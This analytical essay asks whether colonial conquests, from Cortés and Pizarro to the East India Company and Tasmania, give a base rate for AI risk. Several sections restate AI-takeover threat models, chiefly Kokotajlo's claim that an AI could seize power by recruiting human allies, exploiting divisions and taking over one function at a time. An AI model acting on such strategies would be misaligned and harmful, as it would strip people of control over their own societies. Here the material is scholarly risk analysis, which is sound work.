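# Outcomes of contact between technologically unequal human societies as a base rate for AI

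## What does it mean to use colonial contact as a base rate for AI?

Between the early 1400s and 1914, European states, settlers and trading companies pushed into the Americas, Africa, Asia, Australia and the Pacific. They eventually held an advantage in ships and guns almost everywhere they went. By 1914, only a few of the societies they had dealt with still governed themselves, and some had lost most of their people. Several writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) take this history as evidence about humanity's own prospects. In its simplest form, their argument is that technologically weaker societies usually fared badly after contact with stronger ones, and humanity may soon be the weaker party in its dealings with AI, so humanity should expect to fare badly. "Contact" here means the start of sustained dealings between two societies, including trade, settlement and war.

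Spencer Greenberg, host of the podcast Clearer Thinking, discussed superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) with Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Greenberg said that a group with swords will always lose to a group with guns, and that it is "not even a fair fight".

The side with better technology does not always win. At Isandlwana in January 1879, a Zulu army that fought mainly with spears destroyed a British column armed with modern rifles, though Britain still won the war within the year. Such exceptions don't refute the argument, because it concerns the fate of whole societies and requires only that the side with better technology usually prevails.

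Bourgon was describing an actor that gains a decisive advantage over everyone else by possessing a superintelligence. That actor could be a company or a government, in which case the stronger party is still a group of people and the colonial comparison is fairly direct. The argument about AI risk usually treats the AI itself as the stronger party, which makes the comparison less direct.

### What the argument assumes

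Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

- When a large technological gap separated two societies, the weaker one usually fared badly.
- The gap itself did most of the harm, and not something that merely came along with it, such as disease.
- AI systems may come to exceed humanity in power by a similar or larger margin.
- Such systems would treat people roughly as colonising societies treated weaker ones.

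Historians can test the claims about frequency and cause, but historical evidence cannot settle the other two, which are about AI. A reader may accept both historical claims and still reject the conclusion, or may think the history is badly misread but fear AI for other reasons.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defended the claim about power on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026). He said people have never managed to make a safe human being; employees steal data and spouses cheat. Societies cope, he argued, because all humans have about the same power and intelligence, so a group can restrain an individual. A system "a million times smarter" would end that rough equality. His argument supports the idea of a gap in power but does not show how the stronger party would behave.

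On another show, Triggernometry (2026), Yampolskiy argued that a superintelligence could kill people without hating them. As a hypothetical, he said it might cool the planet because computers run more efficiently in the cold, and people would die as a side effect. This resembles much of colonial history, in which settlers wanted the land and gave little thought to what would happen to the people living there. But unlike the settlers' aims, which are documented, a future AI system's aims are a guess. Critics of the comparison object most strongly on this point, and some deny that an AI system would have any aims of its own.

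### Four outcomes between the 1400s and 1914

"Fared badly" covers very different fates, so any count needs categories, and four are enough. Destruction is the loss of most of a people's population, or the end of the people as a functioning society, from any cause. Subjugation is the loss of self-government to the stronger party, whether or not the population survives. Semi-colonial status combines formal independence with foreign control over matters such as tariffs, courts, debt or ports. Independence means that a society kept its self-government and either avoided such controls or got rid of them.

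| Date | Event | Outcome for the weaker society |
|---|---|---|
| 1402–1496 | Expeditions in the service of Castile conquer the Canary Islands, and the native islanders disappear as a separate people | Destruction |
| 1492 to about 1550 | Spain colonises Hispaniola; disease, forced labour and violence kill most of the Taíno | Destruction |
| 1519–1521 | Hernán Cortés and his indigenous allies bring down the Aztec Empire | Subjugation, with the loss of most of the population over the following century |
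| 1757–1858 | The British East India Company extends its rule over much of India, and the Crown then takes over | Subjugation |
| 1842 | Britain makes China open five ports and give up Hong Kong | Semi-colonial status |
| 1881 | European creditors gain control of part of the Ottoman Empire's revenue | Semi-colonial status |
| 1896 | Ethiopia defeats an Italian invasion at Adwa | Independence |
| 1899 | Japan ends the right of Westerners to trial under their own countries' law | Independence |

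Two of these rows show how a count can go wrong. The Aztecs belong under both destruction and subjugation, so anyone counting must either allow a society to be counted twice or count each one only under its worst outcome. Japan's category depends on the date. In 1870 it was bound by unequal treaties, which a stronger side imposes by force or threat to gain privileges it does not grant in return. By 1914 it was free of those treaties and had its own empire.

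The categories apply fairly well to AI. Human extinction would count as destruction. An AI takeover, in which AI systems rather than people hold decisive power over the world, could lead to destruction or only to subjugation. A host of Triggernometry suggested that people might end up as well-kept pets. Yampolskiy agreed that this was among the better possibilities, but pointed out that owners sometimes have their pets neutered or put down. People kept this way would be subjugated survivors in the terms used here. In a semi-colonial future, elected governments might remain in office while AI systems controlled the revenue and the courts in practice.

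### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is the share of past cases of some kind that ended in a given outcome, used as a starting estimate for a new case. Those past cases are called the reference class. When insurers price a car policy for a new customer, for example, they start with the accident rate among drivers of the same age, then adjust for whatever else they know.

Suppose a historian finds 20 contacts between unequal societies and files each under its worst outcome. Suppose also that eight of the 20 weaker societies had a standing army and an administration that collected taxes. The figures here are invented:

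| Outcome | All 20 societies | The 8 with an army and administration |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction | 6 (30%) | 1 (12.5%) |
| Subjugation | 9 (45%) | 3 (37.5%) |
| Semi-colonial status | 3 (15%) | 2 (25%) |
| Independence | 2 (10%) | 2 (25%) |

If the reference class is all 20 societies, the base rate is 30% for destruction and 10% for staying independent. If it includes only the organised states, the rates are 12.5% and 25%. The rates differ only because different past cases count as similar to the new one.

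It is unclear which of these societies humanity most resembles. The present world has armies, administrations and science, which makes it more like Japan than the Taíno. But if Yampolskiy is right about the size of the gap between humans and AI, it could be wider than any that has ever separated two human societies. Humanity's position might then be closer to that of the worst-hit societies, or unlike any case in the table.

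This kind of base rate also applies only if AI becomes a separate and much stronger party. In the invented table, 15 of the 20 societies (75%) were destroyed or subjugated. Someone who thinks AI has a 40% chance of becoming such a party would multiply the two numbers and get 30%. With the eight organised states as the reference class, the same person would get 20%. The record of contact can't be used to estimate the risk in the remaining 60% of possibilities, where AI stays weaker than people or remains their tool.

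### From extraterrestrials to AI

The comparison predates concern about AI. H. G. Wells opened *The War of the Worlds* (1898) by likening the Martian invasion of England to what European settlers had done to the Tasmanians, and later writers on extraterrestrial life repeatedly made similar comparisons.

In the blog post *Aliens*, Peter Turchin, a scholar of long-run social change, argued that history is "the only empirical base" for thinking about first contact with aliens. He used the meeting of Europeans and American Indians as his model. Germs devastated the American populations, and Europeans conquered and enslaved some peoples and committed genocide against others. Most survivors ended up with the newcomers' religion and language. Turchin called this result "ethnocide", the more or less complete replacement of one culture by another, and noted that it can happen without mass killing.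 He thought the Soviet science fiction of his youth was naive to assume that any civilisation able to cross interstellar space would have reached communism and would therefore be kind. He found the Western version, in which advanced aliens are peaceful democrats, equally naive. Even high-minded aliens, he thought, might be appalled at how people run the planet and decide to run it for them.

Turchin also answered the objection that societies become less violent as they advance. He accepted that a person's risk of being killed by someone else has fallen at least tenfold over several thousand years. But he thought it fell because people learned to cooperate in ever larger groups, and that peace within a group does little to protect outsiders. Wars between culturally distant peoples have been the most likely to end in atrocity. This is a real pattern to build on, but he based his account of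 contact itself on a single encounter, in which disease caused a large share of the deaths.

In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (2011), Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman objected to this way of arguing. They saw "a tendency to jump to conclusions" in earlier writing, where writers settled on whichever scenario matched their hopes or fears. They instead laid out many scenarios and sorted them into beneficial, neutral and harmful ones.

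They thought that humanity would almost certainly lose a fight with any civilisation able to reach Earth, perhaps so badly that human civilisation would not survive. Humans have had radio for only about a century, so the visitors would probably have had advanced technology for far longer. They therefore asked what the visitors would want. A selfish civilisation might take what it liked, while a universalist one, which values everyone's interests equally, might use its superiority to solve human problems.

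The Europeans who crossed the oceans had the means to dominate, and they also went looking for gold, land, trade or converts, so the colonial record does not separate the effects of strength from those of motive. A base rate taken from their conquests therefore applies to strong parties that already wanted something from the weaker ones.

Writers on AI often list historical conquests and draw a separate lesson from each. Cortés had a small expedition and won by recruiting peoples who resented Aztec rule, so an AI system with few resources might work through human allies. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa and used the empire's own chain of command against it. The East India Company started as a trading firm and ended up with an army and a tax system, which suggests that an AI system could gain power without a coup, as people hand over one practical function after another.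 Some lists include cases outside European expansion. In 1644 the Ming general Wu Sangui let Manchu forces through the Great Wall to help against a rebel army, and the Manchus went on to rule China until 1912. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has used the Spanish and Portuguese conquests to argue at greater length that a small force with modest advantages can take over a large region.

The phrase "guns against sticks" is attributed to Yampolskiy as a comparison between colonial conquest and AI, but on Triggernometry he said the example he frequently uses is squirrels and humans. Squirrels know nothing of guns or traps, so they could not describe how people might wipe them out. This is a different reference class from colonial contact, because the Aztecs and the Zulu could see what a gun did, and weaker societies could buy guns, hire foreign instructors and sign treaties, none of which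 squirrels can do. If AI stands to people as people stand to squirrels, Japan's escape is very weak evidence about what will happen to humanity.

Other authors use colonialism to make different points about AI. Couldry and Mejias (2026), in *AI's Colonial Reckoning*, focus on technology companies that extract data from people. Degroot (2026), in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, reverses the roles and finds echoes of empire in the human exploitation of machines.

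### Precedent and frequency

A list of conquests is a good answer to someone who thinks a takeover is impossible, because one clear case is enough to show that a few hundred men can bring down an empire. By the same logic, Ethiopia and Japan show that a society can hold out against a technologically stronger one.

A longer list of precedents does not help establish how often an outcome occurs. In the invented example, a writer could describe the 15 societies that suffered destruction or subjugation, leave out the other five, and get every detail right. The list would be the same if those 15 defeats came from 1,500 contacts instead of 20. Baum and colleagues similarly warned readers not to infer that harm to humanity was likely just because a relatively large number of their scenarios fell under that heading. They declined to give probabilities.

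Some confident estimates in this debate are not based on frequencies. Yampolskiy has widely been reported as putting the probability that AI will cause human extinction above 99%. When the host of The Great Simplification asked him about the figure, he said it expresses his view that nobody can build a controlled superintelligence, much as nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. The estimate depends on whether he is right about that, so historical evidence such as the conquest of Mexico or the number of societies that survived contact with Europe hardly affects it.

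To calculate a real base rate, someone has to list the contacts before looking at how they ended, include the ones that ended quietly, and apply the same definitions to all of them. They also have to decide what counts as one society. They could count Australia in 1788 as a single case or as more than 200 separate peoples, and every percentage depends on that choice.

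## How did small European forces take over large empires?

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and a little over two years later he held the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, who became governor of Portugal's outposts in Asia, took several of the main ports of the Indian Ocean between 1507 and 1515, usually with fewer than 2,000 Europeans. The East India Company held a few settlements in India in 1756 and was the strongest power there by 1818.

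Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, used the Spanish and Portuguese cases to argue that an AI system could take over the world from a small start. He wrote as a self-described non-historian, so his figures need checking. These are rough estimates for some of the decisive battles:

| Battle | European-led force | Europeans in it | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
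| Malacca, 1511 | about 1,200 | about 900 | up to 20,000, by Portuguese accounts |
| Tenochtitlan, 1521 | about 100,000 | about 1,000 | about 40,000 |
| Cajamarca, 1532 | 168 and a few auxiliaries | 168 | several thousand mostly unarmed attendants, with an army of 40,000 or more nearby |
| Plassey, 1757 | about 3,000 | about 1,000 | about 50,000, most of whom did not fight |
| Buxar, 1764 | about 7,000 | under 1,000 | about 40,000 |

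At Tenochtitlan, the largest of these battles, the European-led side had the bigger army.

### Mexico, 1519–1521

Cortés sailed from Cuba in defiance of its governor, Diego Velázquez. In early September 1519 he marched into Tlaxcala, a state east of the Aztec capital that had stayed independent of the empire for decades. The Tlaxcalans fought him before becoming his allies. HistoryNet describes one clash in which the Spaniards claimed 17 enemy dead, while four of their own men suffered serious wounds and two horses died. Armour kept Spanish losses low, but Cortés had only 13 horses left and could not have sustained many more days like that.

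Politics inside Tlaxcala ended the fighting. According to the historian Ross Hassig, the rulers sent their general, Xicotencatl, four orders to stop, then told the army not to obey him. Troops from an allied city and from one of Tlaxcala's four provinces went home, and he gave in.

Cortés entered Tenochtitlan, the island capital, on 8 November 1519. He took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and gave orders through him for several months. Then Velázquez sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés with a force about twice the size of his. Cortés marched to the coast, beat Narváez and recruited his men. While he was away, the garrison he had left in the capital massacred nobles at a religious festival, and the city revolted. Moctezuma died, leaving Cortés without a hostage. Cortés fled on the night of 30 June 1520 and lost two thirds of his men (Fitch 2004, *Some Interpretive Ideas*).

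The survivors reached Tlaxcala, where Xicotencatl argued against renewing the alliance and the rulers overruled him again. Over the following months Cortés and the Tlaxcalans won over or defeated other cities, and most of the city-states in the Valley of Mexico sent men against the capital. The siege of Tenochtitlan ran from 26 May to 13 August 1521. Navarrete Linares (2021), in *El tamaño de la guerra de 1521*, estimates that about 100,000 attackers, supported by 20,000 to 30,000 porters and helpers, faced about 40,000 defenders. On that estimate the attackers outnumbered the defenders five to two and about one in a hundred of them was Spanish, though Navarrete Linares warns that the numbers are uncertain. Kokotajlo gives much wider ranges, with 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors on the Spanish side and 80,000 to 300,000 on the Aztec side, so Cortés may or may not still have been outnumbered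 at the end.

Their weapons kept the Spaniards alive long enough to become useful allies. Steel swords lasted longer than obsidian blades, and nobody in Mexico had faced cavalry before. Cortés had thirteen small warships built for the lake, and they cut off the city's food. But Hennessy (1993), in *The Nature of the Conquest and the Conquistadors*, stresses that the advantage shrank quickly once the novelty wore off. Cannon were clumsy and needed dry powder, and some Spaniards swapped their armour for the padded cloth that Aztec soldiers wore.

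A shared financial stake kept the expedition together. Hennessy describes such expeditions as partnerships in which the leaders shared the costs, the Crown took a fifth of the booty and horsemen received a double share. A captain could raise such a force with little help from the state. The prospect of gold also helped persuade Narváez's men to change sides.

### Peru, from 1532

Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war in which Atahualpa had defeated his half-brother Huascar for the Inca throne. Many people in the south still regarded Atahualpa as an enemy. Hennessy notes that very few of the 168 Spaniards at Cajamarca had fought in Europe, but that half were veterans of earlier ventures in the Americas.

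On 16 November 1532 Atahualpa came to meet the Spaniards in the town square with several thousand attendants, few of them armed. The Spaniards charged out of the surrounding buildings, killed a great many of the attendants and seized him. His army, camped outside the town, did not attack. Kokotajlo suggests that its commanders feared for the emperor's life. That seems right, since Atahualpa's orders kept the peace for months while his subjects collected a huge ransom in gold and silver. Pizarro had him executed in July 1533 anyway.

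Capturing the ruler helped the Spaniards more in Peru than in Mexico, because the Inca state ran on orders from the top. They then benefited from existing divisions. Huascar's supporters welcomed them into Cuzco, the capital, and peoples whom the Incas had conquered supplied soldiers. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent books on the conquests, Dyck (2024) mentions the thousands of Cañari warriors who marched north with one of Pizarro's captains.

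Manco Inca's rebellion is much better evidence than the ambush of how the two sides fared in open war. In 1536 Manco, whom Pizarro had put on the throne as a puppet, rebelled and besieged Cuzco with an army that may have exceeded 100,000. About 190 Spaniards and their native allies held the city for months. Horses and steel gave the Spaniards a large advantage on flat ground but a smaller one in the mountain passes, where Manco's forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. The Incas also adapted quickly, capturing horses and making Spanish prisoners manufacture gunpowder. Manco never retook Cuzco, but he and his successors kept an independent state in the forested hills at Vilcabamba until 1572, 40 years after Cajamarca.

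The treasure drew more Spaniards to Peru, and they helped Pizarro hold it. The treasure also set off a war among the conquerors over how to divide the spoils, and Pizarro died in that war.

### Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean

Albuquerque wanted harbours and had no plan to rule the lands behind them. Portuguese ships had first reached India in 1498, and the king in Lisbon hoped to control the spice trade by holding the places the spices had to pass through. In 1507 Albuquerque forced Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, to agree to pay tribute, but several of his captains deserted and he had to leave. He took Goa early in 1510, lost it within months to the army of Bijapur and took it back in November. In 1511 he took Malacca, which commanded the strait between India and China.

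Albuquerque's enemies had gunpowder, and Kokotajlo points out that in several battles they had more cannon than he did. The main Portuguese advantage was ships that could carry heavy guns across an ocean. A small force with such ships could choose where to attack, leave when it was losing and supply a captured fort by sea. The Portuguese also had local allies. Timoji, a Hindu privateer, proposed the attack on Goa and brought men and boats for it, and the ruler of Cochin had already given the Portuguese a base because he wanted help against his rival in Calicut. Capturing a ruler played a part only at Hormuz. Albuquerque returned there in 1515, had the minister who dominated the young king killed at a meeting, and kept the king on his throne as a client. Customs duties then helped to pay for the garrisons.

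Kokotajlo is too generous in writing that Albuquerque completed his plan by 1513. The defenders of Calicut had repelled a Portuguese assault in January 1510 and killed one of its two commanders. Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea, beat Albuquerque off in 1513, and Portugal never closed that route for long. Kokotajlo also said, in the June 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that the campaign involved defeating the Ottoman Empire in several naval battles. The main naval victory of those years, off Diu in 1509, was over a fleet from Mamluk Egypt and its Indian allies, and Albuquerque's predecessor won it. It is still remarkable that a kingdom of perhaps a million people held a chain of forts from East Africa to Malaya, and neither an epidemic nor a civil war explains it.

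### The East India Company, 1757–1818

By the 1750s the Mughal emperor had lost control of most of India to provincial rulers. One of them, Siraj ud-Daulah of Bengal, captured the East India Company's settlement at Calcutta in 1756. He had also alienated his own commander, Mir Jafar, and the province's leading bankers, the Jagat Seths, who plotted against him. Robert Clive, a Company officer, joined the plot. At Plassey, on 23 June 1757, Clive's 3,000 men, two thirds of them Indian, faced an army of about 50,000. Mir Jafar and his fellow conspirators commanded most of that army and kept their troops out of the fighting. Mir Jafar became ruler and paid the British for their help, including £234,000 to Clive.

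At the Battle of Buxar in October 1764, three rulers, including the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II, combined their forces and lost to an East India Company army about a sixth as large, which fired and manoeuvred with much better discipline. In 1765 the emperor granted the Company the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, where more than 20 million people lived.

After that, the Company kept expanding mainly because of its money. Bengal's taxes paid for sepoys (Indian soldiers), who won territory that brought in more taxes. The Company could also borrow from Indian bankers, who trusted it to repay them, and it stationed troops with friendly princes at the princes' expense. By the early 1800s it had around 200,000 soldiers, nearly all Indian. The gap in weapons was small by then. Mysore, in the south, used iron-cased rockets, and the Marathas, who dominated western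 and central India, had good artillery and infantry drilled by Europeans. The Marathas forced one Company army to surrender in 1779 and Mysore destroyed another in 1780, but the Company could afford to replace both.

The Company also took on its rivals one at a time. In 1790–92 the Marathas and the ruler of Hyderabad fought beside it against Mysore, which fell in 1799. The Company then fought the Marathas in 1803 and finally defeated them in 1818, 61 years after Plassey.

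### Winning without being stronger than everyone combined

Kokotajlo thought the conquistadors showed that an AI system starting in one laboratory, with little money and no army, would not need almost godlike technology to take over. He was answering the common view that it would, because it would have to become stronger than the rest of the world put together. In his account, a military takeover is largely a matter of persuading people to obey. The conqueror beats one rival, and the defeated and the undecided join what now looks like the winning side, partly because they expect others to do the same. The enlarged force then takes on the next rival.

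Suppose ten cities have 1,000 warriors each, and a newcomer has a force worth 1,200. The cities together would easily defeat it. But if it fights them one at a time and gains 500 warriors from each city it beats, its force is worth 4,200 after six victories, which for the first time exceeds the combined strength of the remaining cities, now 4,000. Losses in battle would slow this process, but the newcomer doesn't need to start with a force anywhere near the cities' original total of 10,000.

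The example works only if the cities do not unite and the defeated add more strength than it takes to hold them. A reader of the talk doubted the second condition, since occupying a country takes soldiers. Kokotajlo replied that about 98% of Cortés's army was native while he was still fighting the Aztecs, and that he sent native armies against their neighbours soon after the capital fell. According to Dyck's review, central Mexican soldiers did far outnumber Spaniards in the invasion of Guatemala. Another reader suggested that conquest may spread like an epidemic, so that once an advantage passes some threshold, the extent of the conquest depends more on how many people there are to conquer than on the size of the advantage. Kokotajlo accepted this. When a reader asked why no empire had ever covered the world, he also conceded that empires become harder to run as they grow, because of distance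 and language.

He thought technology alone was too small an advantage to explain the results. He asked what would have happened if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left. He doubted that they would have taken Mexico, even though they knew the country far better. He guessed that the Europeans also had greater skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands and the Caribbean, and the Portuguese had been raiding and building forts along the African coast for most of a century. Pizarro could also learn from Cortés, while the Incas had apparently heard nothing of what had happened in Mexico.

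There is decent evidence that experience with the other side was an advantage. Half the Spaniards at Cajamarca were veterans of the Americas, and seizing a local ruler was standard Spanish practice well before Cortés tried it. Local people who understood the Spaniards were also much harder for them to manipulate. Paquiquineo, a man from the Chesapeake region, spent about nine years among the Spaniards and took the name Don Luis de Velasco before returning home with a party of missionaries. In 1571 he led an attack that killed all but one of the Europeans. The New York Review of Books reports that Philip II then cancelled further exploration of that coast.

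### Native allies and their own wars

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall argues that native people saw the fighting as a civil war of their own, in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. According to SuperSummary's study guide, the book's last chapter gives five causes of the Spanish victory: epidemics, disunity among native peoples, the steel sword, different customs of war, and a wider age of expansion that included the Aztec and Inca empires.

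The familiar picture of a few hundred heroes comes largely from documents that conquistadors wrote to win rewards from the Crown. *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest* notes that these reports deliberately understated native forces, and that the Tlaxcalans responded with their own record, which shows them rescuing Cortés during the siege. The Tlaxcalans were also seeking favours. In *Native conquistadors*, Carballo (2021) compares two native accounts of the same first meeting with Cortés. An illustrated history from Tlaxcala shows local people welcoming him with turkeys, while a map by the neighbouring Otomi shows horsemen beheading people. The story that Mexicans took the Spaniards for gods is also unreliable. In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), the historian Camilla Townsend traces it to a 1552 book whose author had never crossed the Atlantic, and Kokotajlo also rejects it.

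Tlaxcala renewed its alliance with the Spaniards in 1520, just after their worst defeat, because it had its own war against Tenochtitlan and thought they could still help win it. Its decision is hard to explain simply by victories attracting allies. If the Tlaxcalans had only been backing a winner, that was the time to finish the Spaniards off, as Xicotencatl wanted. The cities that joined the Spaniards in the following months fit Kokotajlo's model better, though several had grievances of their own. At Texcoco, a prince named Ixtlilxochitl joined Cortés while his family was fighting over the throne. *The Native Conquistador*, an English translation of a history of the conquest by his great-great-grandson Alva Ixtlilxochitl, presents the prince as its hero.

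Kokotajlo asked why no local ruler managed to exploit the divisions among the Spaniards and come out on top. The Tlaxcalans tried something close to this, and for a while it worked. They destroyed their old enemy and remained semi-autonomous under Spain for the rest of the century. Carballo explains why they misjudged the longer term. A dominant city in central Mexico normally took tribute from its subjects and left their government and religion alone, so the Tlaxcalans had no reason to expect anything else from Spain, which wanted direct rule. They misread their ally's aims rather than being outwitted.

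Restall also disputes that the conquest was quick. A year after Tenochtitlan fell, the Spaniards were still strengthening their defences and relying on native allies, and Fitch writes that they needed the rest of the century to conquer what is now Mexico. Hennessy, by contrast, calls the defeat of the two empires "clear-cut and irrevocable" in their heartlands and places the long resistance at their edges. Both can be right, because Spanish officials took decades to control daily life in Mexico, but after 1521 nobody there came close to driving them out. The second fact matters more for estimating how long a weaker society has to react.

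Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* complained that Restall sometimes fights straw men. Kokotajlo is harder for him to criticize, because Kokotajlo gives native allies a central role. But Kokotajlo gets the relative sizes wrong when he presents the conquests as a tiny force defeating empires thousands of times its size. In Mexico, a coalition of native states with a small and very effective foreign contingent defeated one city and its remaining allies, and the foreigners then took over the coalition. Kokotajlo's claim that a weak party can end up in charge still holds, but such a party needs people who already want to fight each other and who underestimate what it will do after they win.

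### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denied cherry-picking his examples. He argued that three such conquerors from one small corner of Europe within 30 years could hardly be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors did not have "many failed attempts and a few successes". He added that he had predicted a third case from the first two and then found Albuquerque. When someone at his talk asked about failures, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

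Six of the better-known failures look like this:

| Expedition | Approximate force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hernández de Córdoba, Yucatán, 1517 | 110 | Maya fighters killed about half the men, and he died of his wounds |
| Narváez, Florida, 1528 | 300 marched inland | Four men reached Mexico, eight years later |
| Alvarado, Ecuador, 1534 | 500 Spaniards, with a large native contingent | Many died in the snow of the Andes; he found rival Spaniards in possession and sold them his ships |
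| De Soto, south-eastern North America, 1539–43 | 600 | He died in 1542, and about half his men got out |
| Coronado, from Mexico to the Great Plains, 1540–42 | 300 Spaniards and over 1,000 native allies | He found no rich cities and went home |
| Valdivia, southern Chile, from 1540 | 150 at first | The Mapuche killed him in 1553 and stayed unconquered until the 1880s |

Starvation killed many of these men, but so did native resistance. Their leaders had experience of conquest, but it clearly wasn't sufficient. Narváez had helped to conquer Cuba, and Pedro de Alvarado had been one of Cortés's chief lieutenants. Hernando de Soto had been at Cajamarca, and he used the same method in town after town, seizing chiefs and demanding porters and food. In October 1540 one captive chief, Tascalusa, led him to the fortified town of Mabila, where warriors were waiting in the houses. The Spaniards burned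 the town and killed a great many people, but they lost men, horses and most of their baggage. They gained no province, and the next chief along the route owed Tascalusa no obedience.

Kokotajlo's better reply is that the Americas had no other empires like the Aztec and Inca ones, so most of these expeditions had nothing comparable to conquer. Hennessy's survey supports this. The centralised farming empires, whose dense populations were used to paying tribute, fell quickly. Nomadic and forest peoples, who had no capital to occupy and no emperor to capture, often held out for generations. The Chichimecs of northern Mexico fought Spain for 40 years and made peace only when officials turned to conciliation. In the forests of the upper Amazon, horses were useless and poisoned arrows were as effective as crossbows.

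The charge of cherry-picking is partly fair. Kokotajlo was wrong to suggest that failures were rare, but failures can't refute his main conclusion, which was that such takeovers are "occasionally possible". Adding Albuquerque does little to answer the charge, because Kokotajlo was looking for another success and not for a full list of attempts. The Portuguese also failed at Calicut and Aden in the Indian Ocean, and Chinese fleets drove them off in 1521 and 1522.

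Both Spanish attacks on the great American empires succeeded, although the success rate is lower if Cortés's expulsion in 1520 counts as a separate failure. Including the six expeditions in the table reduces the rate to two out of eight, and a full list of minor ventures would reduce it further.

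## What happened to the Aboriginal peoples of Tasmania and mainland Australia?

The British settlers who came to Tasmania from 1803 had little use for its Aboriginal inhabitants, whereas Cortés, Pizarro and the East India Company relied on conquered people as soldiers, porters and taxpayers. The settlers wanted pasture for sheep, and convicts did most of the work. By 1835 nearly all the Aboriginal people still alive, at most a few hundred, had gone into exile on smaller islands. The Tasmanians have thousands of living descendants, though many Victorians believed they had died out completely, including H. G. Wells, who compared them with the victims of the Martians in *The War of the Worlds*. Historians still disagree about how many Tasmanians there were in 1803, what killed them and whether to call it genocide.

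### Tasmania before the war

Aboriginal people had lived in Tasmania for about 40,000 years, in bands of roughly 30 to 80 people that moved with the seasons. Nobody counted them before the British came, so estimates of their population at that time range from under 2,000 to 20,000. The archaeologist Rhys Jones estimated 3,000 to 5,000 by taking the bands that colonists had recorded, allowing for others that had vanished unrecorded, and assuming about 50 people in each. The historian Lyndall Ryan preferred about 7,000.

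Byard and Maxwell-Stewart (2024), in *Estimating early contact-era populations for lutruwita (Tasmania)*, estimated the original population from the number of survivors, counting at least 311 people alive in January 1831. In their simplest model, infertility from sexually transmitted disease reduces an original population of 100 to about 70 by 1830. Respiratory disease reduces it further to 43, and the loss of land, with the hunger and killing that came with it, leaves about 8. If the 311 survivors were about 8% of the original population, that population was about 3,850. Adding deaths from severe scabies, which leaves people open to fatal infections, raises the estimate to around 7,000 or, with a higher rate of infection, to between 10,000 and 12,000.

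These results depend heavily on how the model combines the causes. The step from 70 to 43 applies a 27.2% death rate, based on a few recorded outbreaks, to the original population instead of the survivors. Applying it to the survivors would lower the estimate of 3,850 to between 1,900 and 3,200, depending on how the model then treats the loss of land. Jones's range is probably the safer starting point, though it could be too low, because settlement destroyed some bands before anyone recorded their names.

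The colony, then called Van Diemen's Land, was small for its first 20 years, with about 2,000 colonists in 1815, most of them near the two main harbours. In May 1804 soldiers and settlers fired on a large Aboriginal hunting party at Risdon Cove, and witnesses' estimates of the dead ranged from three to 50. Aboriginal attacks on colonists still averaged fewer than two a year until 1823.

Sheep farming changed this, and by 1830 the colony had about 24,000 colonists and 680,000 sheep. Aboriginal people had regularly burned the forest to keep it open and attract kangaroos and wallabies. The grassland they had made was also the best land for grazing, and the government gave much of it to free settlers and supplied them with convict shepherds. According to the University of Tasmania's *Frontier Conflict*, in 1826 a grant of 250,000 acres to the Van Diemen's Land Company opened another frontier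 in the north-west.

### The Black War

The Black War was fought in eastern Tasmania from 1824 to 1831. *Frontier Conflict in Van Diemen's Land* (Clements 2013) describes it as hundreds of ambushes. Colonists attacked Aboriginal camps at night, when fires made them easy to find, and Aboriginal warriors attacked huts by day. The warriors used spears and clubs against muskets, but a musket took about half a minute to reload, so they learned to draw a shot and then rush the man who had fired it.

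Clements thinks sex was a key cause of the early violence. Male colonists outnumbered female ones by about six to one in 1822, and frontiersmen abducted Aboriginal women or bargained for them with food. Aboriginal men took revenge, colonists retaliated, and by the late 1820s many settlers thought they would be safe only when the Aboriginal people were gone. Aboriginal warriors were also defending their country. Some shouted at settlers to go away, and they burned crops and killed sheep they did not intend to eat.

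George Arthur, the governor from 1824, at first promised Aboriginal people the protection of British law. In November 1826 he allowed settlers to drive hostile groups away by force, and in April 1828 he banned Aboriginal people from the settled districts. He declared martial law that November. He ordered soldiers to spare women and children but let them shoot anyone who resisted arrest. Other colonists killed Aboriginal people with little fear of punishment, and the courts prosecuted only one colonist for such a killing during the conflict.

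In October 1830 Arthur sent about 2,200 soldiers, convicts and settlers across the settled districts in a line more than 300 kilometres long. He hoped to push the remaining bands onto a peninsula in the south-east and keep them there. This "Black Line" captured two people and killed two, while most of the bands slipped through the gaps. The colonists did not know that they had nearly won before it set out. Only about 300 members of the hostile groups were still alive by then, and a third to two thirds of them were in the line's path.

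This makes Tasmania a poor example of better weapons winning battles. Britain's main advantage was that its ships kept bringing more people and sheep, so the colonists could replace their dead. The Aboriginal bands had no such reinforcements, no large outside power to ally with, and no trade that could supply them with guns.

### Robinson, Wybalenna and Oyster Cove

George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher, ended the war by persuasion. Arthur had put him in charge of a mission on Bruny Island in 1829, and from 1830 he walked through the bush with a party of Aboriginal negotiators, including a young woman named Truganini. He told the bands that the government would protect them if they came in from the bush. On 31 December 1831 his party met the last 26 of the feared Big River and Oyster Bay people.

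Robinson then went after the western bands, who had taken little part in the war. After a hostile encounter in September 1832, he was prepared to use force. Nearly everyone he brought in was shipped by the government to Flinders Island, in Bass Strait, where the settlement of Wybalenna was supposed to keep them safe and turn them into Christian farmers. In 1846 the people there petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they were free people who had given up their country under an agreement with Arthur.

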